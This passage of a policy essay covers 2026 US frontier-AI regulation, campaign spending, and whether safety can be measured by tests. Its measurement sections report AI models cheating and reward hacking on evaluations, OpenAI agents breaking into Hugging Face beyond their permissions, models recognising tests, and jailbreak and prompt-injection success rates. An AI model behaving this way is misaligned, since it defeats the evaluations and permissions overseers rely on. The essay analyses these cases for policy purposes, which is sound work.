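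OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which included yearly audits, but had since committed to independent evaluators, as had Anthropic. Audits are a smaller burden to OpenAI than a delayed release, and the burden would be smaller still if its rivals had to be audited too. People at the company still disagreed. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to the main campaign group opposing strict AI regulation, and that he abandoned a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested.

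Anthropic's position is also more mixed than its pro-regulation reputation suggests. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model first and justify the order afterwards.

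Requiring a court order first would protect developers from a repeat of June, which may be why Anthropic wanted it, but it would slow the government down when a danger really was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Preemption in the federal bills

Industry had lost the argument for overriding state laws with nothing in return, so the debate in 2026 was over what Congress should offer in exchange. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verifiers with a three-year limit on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state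 laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Unlike a floor, a ceiling prevents states from adding stricter duties to the federal ones. She also said the draft gave up existing state protections, but the Washington Examiner thought it would leave laws such as Illinois's SB 315 in place. The critics had a stronger case about future state laws.

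The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, has a more specific clause that would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says this limits preemption to the functions the Act covers. That seems a fair trade if the federal duties are strong, but if they turn out to be weak, states could not add stronger ones in those areas.

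A Utah bill is an example of what the clause could block. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed making AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would apparently block the requirements for protocols and incident reports, though perhaps not the protection for employees. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a Washington panel on December 1, according to Keith.

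Fiefia wants the federal government to regulate catastrophic risks from frontier AI that cross state lines, and the states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The bill's sponsors would divide the work in much the same way. But he objects to the waiting period, during which Utah could not respond to a new danger even if federal officials ignored it.

Trahan accepted much of this criticism. Her November 19 outline would turn the clause into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. That is a problem for CCIA, whose president, Matt Schruers, wants one national approach. Developers would still have to follow Illinois's audit rules if those were stricter, so companies would have accepted federal duties without getting the uniformity they wanted in exchange.

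CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the frontier safety laws bind only a handful of companies. In Keith's account, Schruers's strongest example of conflicting rules was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information that could prove them. He is right that it is hard to comply with both, but this conflict has little to do with whether New York should receive incident reports from OpenAI.

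Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. If it did, few states would have reason to go further. Courts could settle direct conflicts under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails, so Congress would not need a special preemption clause. This would give companies most of the uniformity they ask for, but with stricter rules than most of them want.

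In the Senate, Cruz moved further than almost anyone. A year after leading the effort for a moratorium, he was negotiating with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, Stan reported in September. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so Cruz had not given up on preemption. Cantwell publicly objected on September 9 (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The negotiations had stalled by the day of the White House accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

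### Unions and state Republicans

Unions supported SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2026 some of them spent money on election campaigning over AI. Two teachers' organisations, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that also receives money from AI-industry employees. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) classes the group with the "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI and want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money. The populists have often sided with people worried about extinction. But someone who mainly fears lost jobs would get little from a law that requires testing AI models for biological weapons risks, so the two groups may want different bills.

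Many state Republicans have resisted Trump on preemption, beginning with the 17 governors who opposed the moratorium. Some have disagreed with the industry donors who supported them. Leading the Future, the main campaign network for light regulation, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida in November. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

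### Campaign money and the midterms

Two networks did most of the AI industry's campaign spending. Both are built around *super PACs*, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Both get much of their money from technology companies and investors who promote AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic funds an affiliated non-profit |
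| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Binding rules for frontier developers |
| Reported spending, 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's report. Gage, using federal records, gave lower figures of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups together. The networks' totals probably include money that federal candidate records leave out, such as spending on advertisements for Donalds, who was running for state office. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm but, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), stipulated that the money could not be used for electioneering. The gift could still free other donors' money for campaigns.

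Sledge found in federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act. Bores ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City and lost in June. By NDTV Profit's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

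The victory hurt the industry side considerably. It mobilised safety advocates and provoked the employee protests that led Brockman to withdraw his second gift. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

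Leading the Future's 85% success rate means little. According to Gage, its winners were mostly in safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. The largest was a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. An affiliated group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), but she lost to a Democrat. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

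Public First's record doesn't prove that safety money wins elections either. The group supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in the same landslide.

Scott Wiener won the San Francisco House seat now held by Nancy Pelosi, who opposed his SB 1047. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat.

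Exit polls suggested that AI influenced voters more than some analysts thought. In an NBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The poll and Hashim can both be right, because the poll question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for local reasons. Voters went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether an AI company such as Anthropic should hire an auditor.

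### What the new Congress could pass

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Passing a strong bill now looks plausible, but enacting one without Trump's agreement looks very difficult.

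Hashim suspects that Congress will pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the election went badly for him and AI companies will tone down their opposition. All three speakers at the December panel were more cautious. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive one would, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be broad. Their caution seems better founded, since Hashim's forecast depends on Trump, who was still praising "self-policing" at the end of September.

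Democrats also disagree among themselves. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release, mandatory incident reports, and safety standards that NIST would write and a statute would make binding. This would combine law and technical standards. Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Other Democratic ideas include a federal charter for AI firms, similar to a bank charter, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

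Senator Bernie Sanders went further in early December by calling AI development a national emergency. The Associated Press reported that a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign the same week to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. These campaigns may help the moderate bills by making them look like a compromise.

State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and few of those states would welcome a federal limit on their laws. According to the National Law Review, Congress will become far less likely to preempt state laws, which would leave the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the rules developers have to follow.

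### Who backs what, as of December 2026

The dates show when each actor took its most recent position, and older positions have their own dates. A dash marks an instrument that the position did not cover.

| Actor | Disclosure | Audits | Power to stop a model | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House (September 2026) | No federal duty proposed (March 2026) | Voluntary; might become law later | No new power proposed (March 2026), but it used export controls in June | For, on AI development (March 2026) |
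| OpenAI (September 2026) | — | Signed the accord's commitment to an outside auditor | — | Preferred federal to state regulation (2024) |
| Anthropic (October 2026) | Endorsed SB 53 (2025) | Outside evaluators, without licences | Only through a court, for an imminent catastrophic risk | For, in part; wording under revision |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's draft (September 2026) | — | Klobuchar wants testing with government experts | Power to block a release, with a right to go to court | For |
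| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | Required | Required yearly for large developers; verifiers for the largest | Emergency orders | Bars new state duties in the areas it covers |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Required | Required, with assigned evaluators | Emergency and corrective orders | A floor; stricter state laws survive |
| Cantwell (November 2026) | Mandatory incident reports | Independent audits before release | — | Against the moratorium (2025) |
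| Sanders and Casar (September 2026) | — | — | Federal approval before deployment; permanent ban on superintelligence | — |
| CCIA (December 2026) | — | Wants agreed technical standards first | — | For one national approach |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah Republican (December 2026) | For, in his own bill | Weighing a mandate | — | Against broad preemption |
| Electronic Privacy Information Center (December 2026) | — | — | — | Against, beyond direct conflicts |

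## Can safety be measured well enough to be required by law?

The trade group CCIA wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before they require one. Senator Cantwell wants NIST to write safety standards that would be binding by statute. They differ partly over the factual question of whether anyone can measure safety well enough to enforce it.

Critics of legal duties argue that a rule without a reliable test is empty if every developer can plausibly claim to comply, and arbitrary if the result depends on which official reads the file. Supporters reply that law has long required reasonable care without a precise test for it. No instrument measures careful driving or surgery, and the judges in the tugboat case had no numerical score for a well-equipped tug.

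Both claims can be true because they are about different things. Reasonable care concerns what people do, so a court can find that a developer skipped an obvious precaution without knowing how dangerous its model was. But an official who wants to block a release has to predict what the model will do, which requires some measurement of the model itself. The critics' claim therefore matters much more for licences and blocking powers than for duties to report incidents or protect model weights.

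### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose testers send a model dangerous requests and count a failure each time it helps. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next, the chance that the model gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, the testers have to rule out models that fail that often or more. A model that fails exactly once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, so a clean run of that length proves little. For 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that such a model would survive it no more than 5% of the time:

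(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or at least 2,995 trials. Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, a shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate to be ruled out.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

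A single failure during testing raises the second figure to about 4,700. The 95% describes how reliable the test is. A model with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 would pass no more than 5% of the time, but this does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

Asking a model 3,000 short questions costs very little, but long tasks, in which it works for hours with software tools, cost much more. At an assumed $100 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $300,000, and the 3 million runs needed to rule out a 1-in-a-million failure would cost $300 million.

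Real tests are often smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several models 475 times each on hacking exercises and counted how often they broke the rules to reach the goal, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Even if a model had never cheated in 475 runs, its true rate could still have been as high as about 0.6%. Every model did cheat, at rates that included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The gap between the highest and lowest of these is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

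The number of trials also matters when a reported rate is zero, because 50 clean trials are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but how much danger the 0% rules out depends on the number of trials.

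### Attackers and untested situations

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the requests the model will receive after release. This can be roughly true for ordinary users. Even then, a low failure rate may not be low enough, since a model that fails on one in 1,000 sensitive requests and receives a million of them a day will fail about 1,000 times a day.

The assumption that requests are random does not hold for people who are trying to cause harm. They keep trying until something works, then reuse and share it. A jailbreak may be one phrasing in a billion, so 3,000 randomly chosen requests would almost certainly miss it, but once somebody has found it, the model may fail nearly every time it is used.

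Attackers got past AI safeguards about 50% of the time when they had ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarised the International AI Safety Report. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a test with only one attempt would have made the safeguards look far stronger than they were.

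The best models have since improved a great deal. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On the same simplified assumption, each attack had about a 1 in 650 chance of working. That is close to the example's 1 in 1,000, but an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding within 450 attempts. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

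Test trials may also not be independent. If testers rephrase 100 questions 30 times each, they have 3,000 trials but may have learned about only 100 situations. If the model treats every version of a question alike, a test with no failures would rule out failure rates above about 3%, not above 0.1%. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges this about GPT-6.2 Astra. Models may therefore behave differently in tests than in use.

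Testing is therefore better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If a model produces working instructions for a nerve agent once, we know it can, even if the other 2,999 trials produced none. A law can require developers to fix or report the failures they find without treating a clean result as proof of safety.

### The same model with two scores

Testers must also decide what software to put around the model, such as its tools and memory. This software is called a *harness*, and it can change a model's score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI models explore unfamiliar games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

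ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and these explain the gap. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapted one.

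ARC-AGI-3 measures general problem-solving, not safety, but a law based on a score would have the same problem. If models scoring above 80% needed a licence, whether GPT-6.2 Astra needed one would depend on the harness used to test it. Neither score is wrong, and ARC Prize publishes both because the standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one better shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

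For a dangerous skill, the higher score is usually the one that matters, because a capable criminal will also look for the best tools. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find the setup that made its model look most capable at solving games, but a developer testing whether its model can help make a weapon has a reason to stop looking once the score is comfortably low. So a legal test would have to specify the harness or require a serious effort to find the strongest one, and somebody other than the developer should check that effort.

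Cheating also distorts scores. METR, a research group that estimates how long a task an AI model can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how it counted the cheating, and it did not trust the results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Small changes in wording can also affect how often models cheat. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt, though it tested only four scenarios.

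### Comparing developers with one test

Measurements too uncertain to certify a model may still be good enough to compare several. Gray Swan's tracker applies 17 benchmarks to models from many developers. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

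Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The small differences at the top are less certain. Gray Swan must have run scenarios more than once to get a rate of 0.8% from 25 scenarios, and repeated runs are better evidence about those scenarios than about the thousands of other situations in which a model might cheat.

A second test, CheatBench, is run by the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11%, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok on both tests, though the versions of Grok may not have been the same. But under a legal limit of 5%, Opus 5.5 would have passed one test and failed the other.

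The test results are less consistent for OpenAI. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's models took the first four places on Gray Swan's list. On CheatBench, the runner-up to Opus 5.5 was Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%, so any OpenAI model included there must have cheated at least that often. A regulator could defend using such tests to identify the worst performers for closer examination, but would have more trouble defending a fine that depended on a few percentage points.

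A good result on one hazard also does not carry over to others. Google made the model that cheated most, and a different Google model best resisted prompt injection. Gray Swan argues that a habit of cheating on small tasks points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, particularly after the Hugging Face breach, but nobody has yet shown that these percentages predict serious accidents.

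### Who chooses the pass mark

Even with a perfectly repeatable test, someone must decide what to count and how much failure to accept. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app said to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. If only two moles in 1,000 are cancerous, an app that calls every mole healthy is also 99.8% accurate but misses every cancer. Likewise, if two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a safety filter that blocks nothing is right 99.8% of the time.

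Developers can instead measure how many cancers the app finds, or how many of its warnings are correct. Improving one often worsens the other, so someone has to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary appointment with a specialist. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the pass mark. Each requires both technical judgement and a judgement about whose losses matter.

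The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy and what level is appropriate. The provider must list and justify its measures. The Act also requires robustness, roughly the ability to keep working when conditions change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act sets no measures or thresholds for robustness either, which leaves providers with too much to interpret and risks arbitrary implementation. The robustness a system needs depends on its use. A self-driving car, for example, needs protection against people who tamper with what it sees, while a model that forecasts epidemics may not.

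This is good support for the critics, since researchers who know the tests still can't tell what the law demands. But these researchers would keep the duty and add detail for each kind of use, on top of general standards. Their worry about arbitrary enforcement is also still a prediction, because authorities cannot fine providers under the Act's high-risk rules until August 2027.

Safety is harder to measure in frontier models than in systems built for one task. Wang and colleagues explain that a single-task system has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs and known right answers, so different evaluators can reproduce each other's results. A general-purpose model has none of these. Testers use sample questions as evidence of its broad abilities, but the results may show little about how it will perform in a particular job. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, which would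 have required developers to assess a model's capacity for critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it. The criticism is strongest for harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring. It is weaker for nerve agents, because working instructions for making them are dangerous in almost any setting.

### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

Legislators can avoid these problems by basing duties on the computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a duty can begin before a dangerous model exists, and an outsider can check the figure against records of the chips used. Wang and colleagues accept technical stand-ins like this one as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself, and when the benefits outweigh the harm. Catastrophic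 risk probably meets the first two conditions, since the July breakouts happened before the models had any customers.

The 10²⁶ compute threshold in the state laws covers the companies it was meant to cover. Alarming new skills, such as Mythos's ability to find software flaws, have mostly appeared first in the largest developers' models. In principle, a compute threshold could also cover harmless projects, such as Wang and colleagues' example of climate modelling. California avoids most of that problem by covering only *foundation models*, those trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

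The more serious problem is that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it overlooked small specialised models, and biology is the clearest case. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences from 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. A legislature can therefore set different thresholds for different hazards, but only for hazards it already knows about.

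Training computation also doesn't account for what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra went through one training process, yet its ARC-AGI-3 scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the amount of reasoning. A model just below the threshold that has good tools and plenty of time to reason could well be more dangerous than a model above it that has neither.

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year. A skill that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so new models with that skill could fall well below the threshold. And as companies spend more on training, models that are no longer exceptional rise above it. No model on the market seems to have reached 10²⁶ operations when lawmakers debated SB 1047 in 2024, but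 within two years the threshold covered the leading developers.

Developers may also design around a technical limit. Wang and colleagues cite EU rules on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered by one technique. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. Similarly, a developer could stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

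How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If a company only has to publish a safety framework, a harmless model above the threshold means some unnecessary paperwork. If the company needs a licence, the same error can delay a useful product for months. Either way, nobody has to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. Under the June executive order, officials instead select models by their hacking ability. This is more directly related to the danger than computation is, but officials must rely on tests whose results vary with the setup.

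### Three ways to write the duty

A model might refuse all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. Two weeks after its release, someone might still publish a jailbreak that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent, and others might copy the method.

**A law that names the test** would leave the state with no case against a developer that passed it. Such a law is clear, treats everyone alike and makes results easy to compare. The federal standard for car seats works this way, but car seats, unlike AI safeguards, don't face people trying to defeat them. Legislators would have to specify the test harness, the software used to run the test, as well as details that any testing standard must fix, such as the number of attempts. If the questions were public, developers could train their models to refuse exactly those. The agency could publish the method, keep the questions confidential and replace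 them regularly, but a developer that failed would then find the result harder to challenge.

**Under a law that requires the developer's own test**, as California's SB 53 in effect does, compliance depends on what the developer promised. If its framework said that experts would spend 200 hours trying to break the safeguards and they spent 20, it broke the law. If it promised only the 3,000 requests, it complied. Developers can change their tests as methods improve, but different developers' results may be impossible to compare. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in reports on models released in 2024. Google published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Anthropic tested a version of Claude that seldom refused, but did not report how well its safeguards worked.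 OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1, and DeepSeek reported neither for V3.

Bowen and colleagues want both kinds of result because the two measure different things. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do with a model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards, and tests with safeguards estimate how hard those safeguards are to defeat. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests may be suitable to offer through a company's own servers but not to release as an open model. Legislators could require both results without setting a pass mark for either.

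**A law that requires only reasonable care** would let the court consider all the evidence. The victims' lawyers could show that researchers had known for years how often repeated attempts succeed, and that the test of 3,000 single requests did not measure this. The developer could show what its competitors did and what more testing would have cost. Of the three, this is the most demanding for a careless company that has passed its tests. It is also the least predictable, because a jailbreak looks obvious once someone has published it, and the jury would judge the developer's precautions already knowing what harm followed.

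A statute could combine these forms by setting a minimum test and also requiring reasonable care. Failing the test would break the law, and a developer that passed could still be liable for not taking reasonable care. This would give small developers a clear starting point and give all developers a reason to do more than pass the test. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this because it pairs minimum requirements for frameworks with a verifier's judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate.

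### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would show whether test results predict what happens after release. California has collected reports of serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from 2027. If developers whose models do badly on common tests report more incidents for the same amount of use, the critics' claim becomes much harder to defend. If there is no connection, a law based on those tests would mostly reward companies for scoring well on them. State officials would need to share the data with researchers, and narrow definitions of an incident may leave too few cases to compare.

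Replication would be quicker to test. Two laboratories could independently apply the same written procedure to the same model. If their results differed by no more than chance would explain, a statute could safely specify the procedure. Developers could also train a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and give it to evaluators who don't know what it is. The share who missed it would give a first estimate of how often evaluations fail to find dangerous behaviour.

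Supporters of reasonable care also need evidence that people would apply the duty consistently. Researchers could test this by giving a dozen panels of judges and engineers the same file on a developer's precautions, without telling them whether an accident followed. If ten panels agreed, the duty would be predictable enough for companies to plan around. If the panels split evenly, it would be fair to call the duty arbitrary.

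Researchers could check a compute threshold by running the same tests of dangerous abilities on models trained with more and fewer than 10²⁶ operations, using the strongest available harness for each, and counting how many models the threshold misclassified. Repeating the count each year would show how quickly the threshold was becoming outdated.

Cheating and jailbreaks happen often enough for studies like these to measure their rates. A mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help may happen once or never, and testers can't measure its rate because they can't stage one. Lawmakers can require precautions against such an attack, but they can't expect measurements to show when those precautions are enough.

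## Do developers do enough without a legal duty?

A test that finds a model dangerous protects people only if the developer acts on the result. People who favour voluntary action expect the leading companies to act, because they understand the dangers best and have a lot to lose from a disaster. People who favour binding duties expect companies to behave well only until doing so becomes expensive. No American law required a frontier developer to publish a safety framework until January 2026, so both sides can point to several years in which companies had no such duty.

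### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number later rose to 20, according to CSIS. The signatories promised to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported. Nobody enforces the promises, and when CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier developers, it found that the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic were the least demanding.

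*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published a framework since the summit, so at least eight signatories have not. Some signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, do not compete to train the most capable models, so this is less alarming than it sounds.

Companies have also promised to let governments test models before release. Four major developers agreed to this at an earlier summit in Britain in November 2023, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the UK's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Participation has since grown, and by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, CSIS found. But the agreements concern models that are about to go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging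 Face during an internal test, and the company was not yet planning to release one of the models involved.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Early scores on voluntary commitments were poor. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI came first with 83%, the average was just over 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The researchers could only score what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

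The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave no company better than a C+ in its December 2025 edition. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its expert graders judge companies partly on what they ought to do, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's published explanations of its revisions, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it affected what the company had to do, for example by narrowing the range of its tests or turning "must" into "may". Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

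The companies clearly identified 36% of material changes, referred vaguely to 34% and did not mention 30%. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies were less open about these, failing to clearly identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that tightened a commitment.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. A Claude model did the first round of coding, on documents that included those of Anthropic, its developer. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked others, but no second person coded them. When a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which pushes up the three-quarters figure. A company may also have a good reason to loosen a commitment, such as learning that one of its tests was useless. The difference in openness is harder to dismiss, because it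 appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could compare it, and careless record-keeping should hide strengthened commitments about as often as weakened ones.

xAI explained none of its four revisions. Anthropic is at the other extreme and has published a marked-up copy of every change to its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked one of those revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, but a reader who relied on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of them or got only a vague idea.

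### Restraint and its limits

Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, though no law required it to. It gave up sales of its strongest model while its rivals remained free to sell theirs. This is good evidence of restraint, but the decision also advertised how capable the model was, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

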